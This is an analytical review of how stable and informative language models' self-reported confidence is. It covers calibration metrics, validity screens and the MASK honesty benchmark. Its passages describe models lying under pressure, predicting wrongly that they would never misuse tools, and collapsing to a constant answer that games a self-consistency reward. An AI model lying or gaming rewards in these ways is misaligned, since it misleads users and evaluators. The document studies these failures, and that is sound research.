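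Moss's argument applies best to language models when the disagreement between a model's answers is meaningful. Suppose a model objects to shutdown when an evaluator asks about it directly but accepts it for a few points in a game. A reliability coefficient that treats the question and the game as interchangeable will be low. An evaluator who reads the answers together may still conclude that the model's objection depends on how the choice is framed, which is a finding about the model. But the pattern has to recur. If another set of samples reversed it, the evaluator would have interpreted noise, and a debate among experts would not help. Mislevy's distinction therefore weakens the strong form of the claim, because a low coefficient does not settle whether the answers can be interpreted, but the evaluator still needs repetition as evidence that the pattern was not an accident.

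### Conclusions about one answer

The strong form is most nearly right when the conclusion concerns a single answer. Suppose the example model's confidence averages 70 percent over all questions, and one call returns 80 percent for a particular question. Because that score is noisy, the best estimate of the question's universe score is closer to the overall average. With a dependability index of 0.39, the estimate is 70 + 0.39 × 10, or about 74 percent.

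Without calling the model, an evaluator who guessed 70 percent for every question would typically be wrong by 22 points. One call reduces the typical error to 17 points, and ten calls spread over five wordings and two orders reduce it to 11. One unstable self-assessment therefore provides a little information, but far too little to justify trusting the figure of 80 percent.

Yes-or-no conclusions are more vulnerable to instability. If a model calls a statement true in six out of ten acceptable presentations and false in four, an evaluator cannot conclude that it believes or disbelieves the statement. The strong form holds for such conclusions, and the "no belief" label in MASK is one way to apply it. The evaluator can still interpret the same data by reporting that the model's answers were divided.

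### Conclusions about a ranking of questions

Noise does much less harm to a ranking, because errors matter only when they reverse the order of two questions. If the example model gives its confidence once on each of two random questions, and the scores follow normal distributions, the question with the higher universe score will receive the higher confidence about 72 percent of the time. Ten calls over five wordings and two orders raise this to 85 percent. The strong form fails here, since even a single call does considerably better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

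The weak form, that evaluators should measure stability before they interpret a score, still applies. When all the questions are hard, the reliability of one call drops to 0.13, and the same comparison is correct about 62 percent of the time. An evaluator who did not know the reliability could not tell the two situations apart. Even when a model's confidence ranks its answers reliably, the more confident answers are not necessarily more likely to be correct, so the evaluator has to check that separately with an answer key.

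The strong form is especially hard to defend for rankings, because semantic entropy ranks questions by how much their answers vary. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was 0.790, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about four times out of five.

### Conclusions about a comparison of models

Averaging confidence over many questions almost eliminates the error caused by unstable individual answers. For the example model, with 200 questions, one prompt and one call per question, that error is only 1.9 points. Effects of wording and option order that are shared by all questions contribute an error of 8.4 points, which adding questions does not reduce.

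Suppose a second model has the same variance components and the evaluator gives both models the same prompt. If the prompt raises or lowers both models' confidence equally, its effect cancels and the difference between their averages has a standard error of 2.6 points. If the prompt affects each model independently, the standard error is 12 points. A ten-point gap would be convincing only in the first case, even though individual answers are equally unstable in both.

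The strong form therefore fails for comparisons as well, because it relies on the wrong kind of instability. A more specific version of the weak form still holds, which requires the evaluator to measure how differently the models respond to the same change of prompt. Testing each model's stability separately does not measure this difference, which can change the result of a comparison. In the study of probes described earlier, the relationship between probe score and model size went from positive to negative when the wording changed.

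Unequal stability can also distort comparisons of models' self-knowledge. Suppose two models have the same true correlation of 0.60 between confidence and success, but a single call has a reliability of 0.42 for one and 0.79 for the other. With a criterion reliability of 0.70, the evaluator will observe correlations of 0.33 and 0.45, and may conclude that the steadier model has better self-knowledge. The steadier model's confidence is more useful to someone who makes only one call per question, but the gap comes entirely from noise and doesn't reflect a difference in what the models can report about themselves. Averaging over more prompts would shrink it.

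## Stated confidence when answers or prompts change

A model's stated confidence can differ between two calls because the model gave a different answer or because it rated the same answer differently. Both happened in the example about the largest moon. Reordering the options changed the answer from Ganymede to Titan, and rewording the question lowered the confidence in Ganymede from 90 to 70 percent. A different answer may warrant a different score, but two different scores for the same answer cannot both be the right probability.

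Xia and colleagues put four sets of 1,000 short factual questions to 11 models, using ten versions of the instruction to answer and no random sampling. Depending on the dataset, 12 to 36 percent of the answers differed in meaning from the answer to the default version. When the meaning stayed the same, stated confidence had an average standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points. The models' answers were much less stable than their confidence in a given answer.

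That test left the request for confidence unchanged. When the researchers reworded the request instead, the standard deviation rose to 8.7 points. Their seven versions used different numerical scales, replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", or offered a list of phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain".

Averages also hide some extreme cases. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but it stated 100 percent confidence under five of the instructions and 0 percent under the other five.

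Answers tend to change on hard questions. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that harmless edits changed answers more on problems that many models get wrong. In one case, a model answered the original problem correctly, but its replies to seven edited versions were three As, two Es and two with no readable answer.

### This answer or the usual answer?

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, Ganymede, in 70 percent of samples and Titan in the rest, and states 70 percent confidence every time. That figure matches how often the model gets this question right, but as a rating of the particular answer, it is too low for Ganymede and far too high for Titan. A user who has only one answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be correct.

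Some evidence suggests that models do rate the particular answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal activity just before the answer, where the model selects its first token, did not affect its stated confidence, but changing certain activity after the answer did. The paper concludes that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than reporting the probabilities that produced the answer.

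*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested whether stated confidence reflects more than the difficulty of the question. With difficulty held constant, stated confidence separated right attempts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models. A score that reflected only difficulty would have reached about 0.50. Questions can't be matched perfectly on difficulty, so remaining differences between them may account for part of the 0.74.

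Xia and colleagues found that confidence depended much less on the answer. They drew ten samples per question and compared confidence in the most common answer with confidence in the least common one. The difference exceeded the variation among answers with the same meaning by an average of only 3 to 8 points across the four datasets. The difference was almost the same when one answer was right and the other wrong (8.9 points) as when both were right or both wrong (8.4 points).

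Their measure ignores the direction of the difference, so a model can score high even when it is more confident in the wrong answer. When asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed perfect sensitivity to the answer by this measure, stating 100 percent confidence in "Convex", which is wrong, and 0 percent in "Concave", which is right.

Kim and Kang tested the same question by writing an answer into the model's reply and letting the model add only the probability. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave the correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22 percent of pairs they gave the wrong answer more confidence. But they gave low confidence, 18 percent on average, to answers of the wrong kind, such as the answer to a different question.

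The spelling of a correct answer mattered more than that. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the models gave the standard form 11.4 points more confidence than another correct form. Their own correct answers matched the standard form 77 percent of the time and the other form 18 percent. Stated confidence may therefore partly reflect how closely an answer resembles what the model usually writes, even when the model is rating one particular answer.

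These results are less contradictory than they look, because AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence. A model that stated 95 percent confidence in every right answer and 92 percent in every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, with a difference of only 3 points. The tasks also differed. *Confidence Comes from Experience* included agents, for which the AUROC was 0.78. An agent may receive signs of failure, such as an error message, that a model answering a trivia question does not.

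### Why perfect calibration can come with a low AUROC

Suppose a model answers 100 questions once each. It has a 0.9 probability of being right on each of 50 questions and a 0.6 probability on each of the other 50, and it states those probabilities as its confidence. The table shows the expected results.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 5 |
| 60% | 30 | 20 |

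The model is perfectly calibrated. The AUROC compares each of the 75 right answers with each of the 25 wrong ones, which makes 1,875 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 20 = 900 pairs. The two are tied in 45 × 5 + 30 × 20 = 825 pairs, which each count as half. The AUROC is therefore (900 + 412.5) / 1,875 = 0.70.

This model's stated confidence on each question equals its success rate on that question. Its AUROC is low because its answers are unstable. A question with a 90 percent success rate still produces a wrong answer one time in ten, and that answer also gets 90 percent confidence. If the model were instead always right on 75 questions and always wrong on 25, its confidence would be 100 percent on the 75 and 0 percent on the 25, and its AUROC would be 1. A low AUROC can therefore reflect unstable answers rather than poor self-assessment.

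The ceiling of 0.70 applies only to scores that depend on the question alone. If the model also gave very low confidence to half of its wrong answers and to none of its correct ones, the AUROC would rise to about 0.85.

Xia and colleagues ran a simulation with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score equal to each question's exact success probability had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83. They present this as a warning that a score can do well on the usual measures without depending on the answer given. The result also shows that an evaluator should not expect an AUROC of 1.00 from a model that knows its own success rates perfectly.

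An evaluator can separate the two explanations for a low AUROC by sampling each question many times, estimating the success rates and calculating the AUROC that those rates would achieve. The evaluator can also compare stated confidence with a different score that depends only on the question. Xia and colleagues' results allow this comparison because one of their methods is a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model generates an answer.

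The AUROC on the four datasets was between 0.64 and 0.82 for the classifier and between 0.60 and 0.66 for stated confidence. The gap was largest on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure facts, at 0.82 against 0.66. Unstable answers cannot explain that gap, since a score that did not use the answers did better. The classifier had one advantage, because the researchers trained it on examples of right and wrong answers. Still, the model's internal state contained useful information that its stated confidence did not reflect.

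### Three formats and a misleading calibration error

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg asked five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to express their confidence in three formats. The first asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the second for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Each model received 500 questions from each of six sets of factual questions and maths problems.

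Before the experiment, the researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between formats. The number and the label correlated at 0.126, the number and the decision at −0.069, and the label and the decision at 0.247.

Range restriction explains part of this. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, which leaves little variation for another format to match. The formats also differ more than the paper's phrase "slightly different prompt templates" suggests, because whether a model passes depends on the penalty as well as on its confidence.

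The models' choices to answer or pass still disagree with their stated confidence. With these rewards, a model that is right with probability p gains an average of 3p − 2 points by answering, so it should answer whenever p exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8 percent of the questions for which they had stated at least 90 percent confidence.

The study also compared stated confidence with two other signals. One was the agreement among ten sampled answers. The other was a probe trained to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether those samples would disagree. All three had similar calibration errors when the researchers pooled the available questions, with an ECE between 0.036 and 0.043. To find out whether the signals were equally informative, the researchers split the Brier score into three parts, a method from the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

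Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(a_k − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The formula applies to N answers grouped by similar confidence. Group k contains n_k answers, with average confidence c_k and accuracy a_k, and ā is the accuracy over all answers. The first term is calibration error, which Murphy calls "reliability" (unrelated to reliability coefficients). The second is resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between groups. Higher resolution lowers the score. The last is uncertainty, which is the same for every signal on the same answers. The formula is exact when all confidence scores within a group are equal.

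In the example with 100 questions, calibration error is zero, resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225 and uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the Brier score is 0.165. If the model had stated 75 percent on every question, resolution would fall to zero and the Brier score would rise to 0.1875, but the ECE would be zero in both cases.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern on the 842 questions for which they had all three signals.

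| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. The models got 28 percent of these questions right, so assigning every answer a confidence of 28 percent would have given a Brier score of 0.202. The Brier score for stated confidence was 15 percent lower than that, and the one for agreement among samples was 28 percent lower.

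The low ECE came from recalibration. The researchers converted the labels to fixed probabilities, then adjusted them for each model and dataset to match accuracy on separate questions. When a score contains little information, this adjustment moves nearly all its values close to the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, recalibrated confidence never exceeded 50 percent. Without adjustment, the scores of 90 or more that the same models gave in the first format would have been far too high.

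Unstable answers do not explain the low resolution either, because agreement among samples also describes the question rather than one answer, and it had twice the resolution on the same questions. Measuring agreement takes about ten times as much computation. The results cover one family of small models, and the table uses only 10 of the study's 30 combinations.

### Token confidence depends on the text before the answer

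Token confidence does not depend on how the model words a rating, but it can still change with the prompt, because the probability of an answer's tokens depends on all the text before them. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the prompt under which they computed token confidence. They tested five open models on four datasets, for 20 combinations. The table compares a bare question with the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

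| Prompt before the answer | Average token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average ECE hardly changed, but only because opposite changes cancelled out. Token confidence was usually too low after a bare question and always too high under the original prompt. The gap in ECE between stated and token confidence changed by 0.287 on average, almost as much as its average size after a bare question, 0.304. For AUROC, the gap changed by 0.189, more than its average size of 0.145.

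The choice of prompt can decide whether stated confidence or token confidence looks better. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which was well above that of token confidence after a bare question but below that of token confidence under the original prompt. The better signal clearly switched in 8 of the 20 combinations under each measure. The effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

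Most of the change in the AUROC gap came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess, which changed the average gap by 0.172. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply changed it by only 0.019. The instruction probably matters because models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, which makes a one-word reply improbable even if the model's confidence in the fact is high. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. Even the plain multiple-choice prompt asked for a single letter, and changing the prompt moved the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better.

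If token confidence on a bare question partly measures the form of the reply, its instability is better evidence of poor measurement than of the model's uncertainty. Kim and Kang recommend measuring token confidence under the prompt that will be used in practice. A threshold chosen under one prompt won't work under another when the average scores differ by 58 points.

### Evidence that stated confidence is stable

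Other studies report much steadier scores. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) put 100 factual questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worded the request for confidence in two ways. One told the model to rate its confidence between 0 and 1, and the other told it to give a confidence score between 0 and 1 with its answer. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude, and at 0.84 and 0.86 when the models could search the web. The made-up model from the earlier sections would reach a correlation of only 0.50 after a change of wording.

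The two requests are nearly identical, however, so the result is weak evidence about larger changes. A correlation also can't reveal a shift that affects all questions equally. The paper's accuracy figures for these two models are inconsistent, which is another reason for caution. It reports that GPT-5 got 75.5 percent of 783 questions right without web search, but a separate breakdown lists 418 wrong answers, which would put accuracy at 47 percent or less.

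Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, ran larger checks with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. On 14,267 factual questions, paraphrasing the prompt changed the Brier score and the ECE of stated confidence by only about 0.02. Setting the maximum of the confidence scale to 1, 20 or 100 made little difference. On multiple-choice questions, the ECE was steady across five versions of the prompt in most of the nine subjects, though in history it ranged from 0.28 to 0.35.

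These checks compare averages, so the conclusion about the model's overall calibration holds across wordings, but a user might still see different confidence for the same answer when the wording changes. The model was also badly calibrated under every wording, with an ECE of about 0.4 on the factual questions.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) likewise found that models stay overconfident when the wording changes. Stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy on average. With a differently phrased request, all five models were still overconfident, and four changed by less than 10 points.

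One possible reason is that the same parts of a model inflate its confidence under different wordings. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified the ten components most important to this inflation in a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Under three other requests for confidence, six to eight of the top ten were the same, although their measured effect varied about threefold.

The newest evidence on individual answers comes from *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash re-rated their own fixed answers to 99 trivia questions. In response to one new prompt, the models gave the probability that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. In response to another, they gave the probability that it was incorrect. Scores differed from the original ratings by 4 to 8 points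 on average, and the scores of 4 to 9 percent of answers crossed a threshold of 80 percent.

The researchers did not send the same request twice, so random sampling may have caused some of these changes, particularly for Sonnet, which did not accept a temperature setting. Sonnet's AUROC ranged from 0.909 to 0.959 across the three requests. Sonnet made only eight errors, so each error accounts for an eighth of the comparisons used to calculate the AUROC.

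### Prompt changes, model size and number of questions

The number of questions cannot explain why Kale's correlations are so much higher than those of Ghosh and colleagues. Even with only 100 questions, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.90. Ghosh and colleagues had thousands of responses, and the interval for their correlation of −0.069 runs from −0.111 to −0.030.

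The size of the prompt change matters. When Xia and colleagues tested seven requests, a model's scores agreed more closely when only the scale or the key word changed than when the model had to choose from a list of phrases. Kale changed a few words, while Ghosh and colleagues replaced a number with a label or a decision.

Model size probably matters too. Xia and colleagues found higher correlations between requests in larger models, and models with up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble with the lists of phrases. But large models can also be inconsistent, since the Mistral model that switched between 0 and 100 percent had 123 billion parameters.

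Newer models' stated confidence may also be more informative. For Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, confidence stated with the answer had AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.956, compared with 0.790 and 0.765 for agreement with three more samples. This reverses the order that Ghosh and colleagues found in small Qwen models, although three samples give only a coarse measure of agreement.

None of these studies tested GPT-5 or Claude with the three formats that Ghosh and colleagues used, or small Qwen models with Kale's two requests. The steadiest results come from large models given small changes of wording, and the least steady from small models given large changes, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to model size and how much to wording.

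For recent large models, the evidence supports using stated confidence to rank questions, as long as the request stays roughly the same. Accepting answers above a fixed threshold is riskier. If a company had accepted every answer that Claude Sonnet 5 rated above 80 percent, switching to the two alternative requests in Meyer and colleagues' test would have changed the decision on 4 and 6 percent of the answers.

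## Stable answers that carry no information

A model can repeat the same self-assessment under every wording and in every sample even when the assessment is unrelated to the truth. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as lying under pressure or dropping a correct answer when a user disagreed, and compared the predictions with the models' behaviour in nine tests. The predictions had a split-half reliability of 0.8 to 0.95, but their average correlation with behaviour was only 0.04.

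Many of the predictions never varied. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted for every MMLU subject that it would drop a correct answer 0 percent of the time. Blandfort and Pawar count a constant prediction as a correlation of zero, which lowers the average correlation. When they showed the models the test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation, 0.28, so the predictions probably reflected general knowledge of AI assistants.

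### Why self-assessments become uniform

Training can lead a model to express nearly the same confidence in every answer. In the experiment with Gemma 3 4B described earlier, Cacioli also trained the model to state its confidence. The target for each question ranged from 5 percent if none of ten sampled answers was correct to 95 percent if all were. The first training set included only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly every target was high. On new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli added the questions that the model usually got wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.774. The one-sided examples therefore kept the model's confidence uniform, but they did not cause the uniformity, because Gemma already gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7 percent of its answers before this training.

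That pattern is a ceiling effect, in which scores pile up at the top of a scale. For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Cacioli gave each of 33 models up to 1,500 MMLU questions and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) analyzed these data and found that the median model gave a score of 90 or more on 91 percent of the questions. Gemma 3 1B gave exactly 100 on 96 percent of them, although it got only 39 percent right. Its AUROC was 0.498, with a 95 percent interval from 0.487 to 0.508, so more questions would be unlikely to reveal a useful signal.

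Most models did better, with an average AUROC of 0.697, because even small differences near the top of the scale can separate right answers from wrong ones. Models may also contain information that their stated confidence does not reflect. A probe of Gemma 3 4B's internal activity reached an AUROC of up to 0.837, far above that of its stated confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found the worst failures where accuracy was low and the model's probabilities were spread over several first tokens, but its stated confidence was still high.

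Stock phrases also produce stable answers that carry no information. On PropensityBench, which tests whether models misuse tools under pressure, every model predicted that it never would, which was 42 percentage points too low on average. Blandfort and Pawar found that "would you" questions tend to produce a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while questions about AI agents in general produce an estimate of frequency. Across eight tests, 72 percent of models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of their answers about AI agents in general.

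Learned denials can also hide accurate information. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models could detect changes made to their internal activity. The researchers then trained five models to prefer answers that affirmed having internal states over the standard denial. Four of the five became better at detecting the changes, even after subtracting false alarms.

### Validity scales

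A person who marks "true" beside every statement in a personality questionnaire is perfectly consistent, but the scores carry little information about that person's health. Questionnaires such as the MMPI-3 and the Personality Assessment Inventory therefore include validity scales to detect random or fixed responding, exaggerated problems, and unrealistically favorable self-descriptions. Clinical psychologists read these scales first and do not interpret the substantive scales if the validity scores exceed set limits.

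*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapted the method to language models. In the main part of the test, a model answered a question, then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet that it was correct. The table shows four of the indices, which keep their clinical names.

| Index | What it measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers that the model keeps | 0.95 or more |
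| Fp | Share of correct answers that the model withdraws | 0.50 or more |
| RBS | Fp minus the share of wrong answers that the model withdraws | Above 0 |
| TRIN | Share of all responses in the more common category, keep or withdraw | None |

A high L indicates blanket confidence, and a high Fp indicates blanket withdrawal. An RBS above zero means the model withdraws correct answers more readily than wrong ones. TRIN measures fixed responding, but it is not used to reach the verdict, because a model that is nearly always right should keep nearly all its answers.

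The study, published in April 2026, tested 20 models on 524 items and flagged four as invalid: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking and Gemma 3 1B. In the other 16, the correlation between keeping an answer and its being correct was weak, averaging 0.18. For example, GPT-5.4, which has a correlation of about this size in the corrected data, kept 88 percent of its correct answers and 61 percent of its wrong ones.

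The April study also reported that the indices were highly reliable across the six parts of the test, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 for L and 0.95 for K (the share of wrong answers on which a model bets). Cacioli later corrected these figures to 0.64 and 0.88. Models that held on to wrong answers in one part therefore tended to do so in the others, but less consistently than the study had suggested. Even a perfectly consistent habit can reveal nothing about which of a model's answers are wrong.

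The screen also passed a simulated policy that kept 80 percent of answers at random. Cacioli considered this acceptable at the time, because the policy's behavior was not extreme and a separate test of correlation with correctness would expose it. A reliability test would also expose it, because two runs of the policy would match on 68 percent of questions, the agreement expected by chance. A model that kept every answer would match itself perfectly, so the evaluator would need the validity screen to catch it.

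### The corrected results

In November 2026, Cacioli published a correction that changed several verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions in one part of the test, but the test software filled in "keep" and "bet" by default, and the analysis counted these responses as confident errors. As a result, the model had appeared to keep wrong answers and withdraw correct ones. The corrected study leaves out that part, which also had unreliable grading, and uses the other 452 questions.

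One model is now invalid, four are indeterminate and 15 are valid. R1 remains invalid because it withdrew 95 percent of its correct answers. It made only six errors, too few to show whether it is less confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The indeterminate models now include Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking. Gemini's responses, reconstructed from the published rates, show why.

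| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 411 | 23 |
| Withdrawn | 17 | 1 |

Gemini kept about 96 percent of both its right and its wrong answers. But it made only 24 errors, so the 95 percent interval for L runs from 0.80 to 0.99, and the model may change its wrong answers more often than this test suggests. Even a model that keeps every wrong answer has to make at least 35 errors before the screen can confirm blanket confidence. A model with an L of exactly 0.95 has to make 139, so an accurate model needs a very long test to produce enough errors.

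Gemma 3 1B, the fourth model flagged in April, is now rated valid. A new rule requires a model to withdraw wrong answers measurably more often than correct ones. In simulations, the rule cut the pass rate of the random 80 percent policy from about half to 2 or 3 percent. It also made Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano indeterminate. Cacioli settled the new rules on the same data, so the verdicts do not test the rules independently. The verdicts are also not very stable, since random halves of the questions reproduced the full verdict at least 90 percent of the time for only 6 of the 20 models.

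Keep-or-withdraw choices are also a poor guide to how well a model's numerical confidence separates correct from incorrect answers. R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Thinking had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77 when they rated their MMLU answers from 0 to 100. Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters passed the keep-or-withdraw screen, but their numerical confidence had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57. Across the 20 models, the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.07. The two tests used different questions as well as different response formats, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered more.

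To screen numerical scores, an evaluator also has to choose a cut point above which confidence counts as high. Twenty-four of the 33 models are invalid with a cut point of 50, because their scores almost never fall below it, but 28 are valid with a cut point of 90.

### Small models at the top of the scale

An earlier screen by Cacioli, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, used a cut point of 50. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance and put 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, all of which failed the screen. On average, the models gave a confidence of at least 95 percent on 91.7 percent of the questions, and two never gave a confidence below 50 percent.

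Each model and format received the same verdict in both random halves of the data. The cut point made failure more likely, but the raw scores show a real ceiling effect. The AUROCs still ranged from 0.527 to 0.683 because the few lower scores contained some information. "Invalid" is therefore too strong a verdict if someone only wants to decide which answers to check first. It is more appropriate for a system that accepts every answer above a threshold, since nearly all answers would pass.

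### Policies or self-reports?

Keep-or-withdraw choices may be trained response policies and not reports about the model. DeepSeek-R1's behaviour gives this some support. On 37 percent of its correct answers, it withdrew the answer but also bet that the answer was correct, which is hard to read as a report of a single level of confidence.

Cacioli agrees that the choices are policies, but replies that the screen only tests whether they carry information about which answers are correct, and this does not require introspection. The same indices would flag a random number generator that kept 95 percent of answers, because its output would be equally useless for finding errors.

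This reply is convincing for practical uses, since someone who needs to find wrong answers can use a signal wherever it comes from. But a model that withdrew its answers to all obscure questions might pass simply because most models get such questions wrong. To find out whether a self-assessment contains anything specific to the model, an evaluator needs a comparison like Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general.

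### Does training for consistency add information?

Developers can train a model to give the same answer when irrelevant features of a prompt change. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used this approach to make models ignore misleading cues. The same training could make confidence scores more reliable in two very different ways.

Suppose training made the example model always state the confidence it previously averaged on each question across wordings, orders and samples. With a true correlation of 0.60 between confidence and success and a criterion reliability of 0.70, the observed correlation for a single call would rise from 0.33 to 0.60 × √0.70 = 0.50. An evaluator could get the same result without training by averaging over a very large number of prompts. Training could instead make the model state 90 percent confidence on every question. A reward for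 consistency alone would score this just as highly, even though the stated confidence would contain no information.

Experiments on ordinary answers show this risk. Many reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), long training of this kind led a model to give nearly the same final answer to every prompt, and its accuracy collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out 68.4 grams for a chemistry problem, then gave 0 as its final answer. The model also answered 0 to a physics problem, and received full reward both times because all its samples agreed.

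Less extreme training can make answers more stable without making them more accurate. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model to give the same yes-or-no answers about chest X-rays when the questions were reworded. The model's answers changed significantly less often, while accuracy went from 84.2 to 82.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance on 158 questions.

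Consistency training can also improve accuracy. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), rewarding a model only for giving similar answers to paraphrased questions raised its trivia accuracy from 42.0 to 51.5 percent. The paper attributes the gain to correct answers recurring across wordings more often than invented ones, although some answers became consistently wrong. The link between consistency and accuracy may depend on the model. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that consistency across paraphrases correlated with higher accuracy in larger models (0.79) but with lower accuracy in smaller ones (−0.51).

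For self-assessments, the reward can compare a model's description of itself with its behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained models this way and at first encountered the same problem. The models often described themselves as following the principle "be safe" in every situation, a description that fits almost any behaviour and predicts very little.

The method worked better when the descriptions had to be specific. In one experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 biased coins. For 50 of them, it saw only sequences of flips, never the probability of heads. Pres and colleagues then rewarded the model for stating probabilities that matched its own flips on 40 of those 50 coins. On the other ten, the R² between stated and actual probabilities rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. The training therefore made the model's self-descriptions more informative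 without showing it the correct probabilities for those coins.

It is less clear that this works for broader descriptions of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the models got better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records. The improvement did not transfer broadly to other tests. The training also changed how the models behaved, so some of the new predictions described their behaviour before training.

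## Honesty evaluations when beliefs are unstable

A model that makes a false statement may be lying, mistaken or inconsistent. An evaluator can recognize a mistake by asking the model about the same fact without pressuring it to answer falsely. Inconsistency is harder to recognize, because a model whose answers vary will sometimes contradict itself even without pressure.

### Why a lie requires a belief

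In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues use a standard philosophical definition of lying. A speaker lies by making a statement S that differs from its belief B, intending someone to accept S as true. A model can therefore lie while saying something true, for example if it wrongly believes that China's emperors built the Great Wall mainly as a symbol but says under pressure that they built it for defence. The benchmark measures accuracy separately, by comparing B with the correct answer.

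Ren and colleagues leave open whether models believe things as people do. They define a belief as an answer that the model gives without pressure and that is consistent with its answers to related questions. This definition requires stability, so the benchmark cannot record a lie when the model's answers are unstable, whatever the model says under pressure. The researchers write each prompt so that a false reply could plausibly mislead someone, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal, but they do not test for intent separately.

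### How MASK checks for a stable belief

MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public and 500 are held back to detect models trained on the test. People wrote the pressure prompts because early machine-written ones were poor. Some prompts are questions about well-known facts in a situation that rewards a false answer. Others are requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, produce disinformation or stand by a falsehood the model has already told.

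The tested model answers the three neutral questions and, for yes-or-no propositions, the two indirect ones. A judge model then converts each reply into a value for the proposition, such as "above 5 percent", and a program compares the values. Vague replies count as evasion. The final verdict on each example is honest, a lie or neither, and "neither" includes both evasion and the "no belief" label. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time.

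The stability check does not cover examples in which the prompt itself supplies the facts. For these, the evaluators ask no neutral questions and assume that the model believes what it has read. They also ask no indirect questions about numerical propositions. At temperature 0, repeating the same question three times reveals little about stability.

Larger models passed the check more often. Ren and colleagues take this as support for treating beliefs as a proper object of study. A simpler explanation is that larger models know more facts, and answers based on knowledge vary less than guesses. Either way, the benchmark can detect lies about more propositions when the model is larger.

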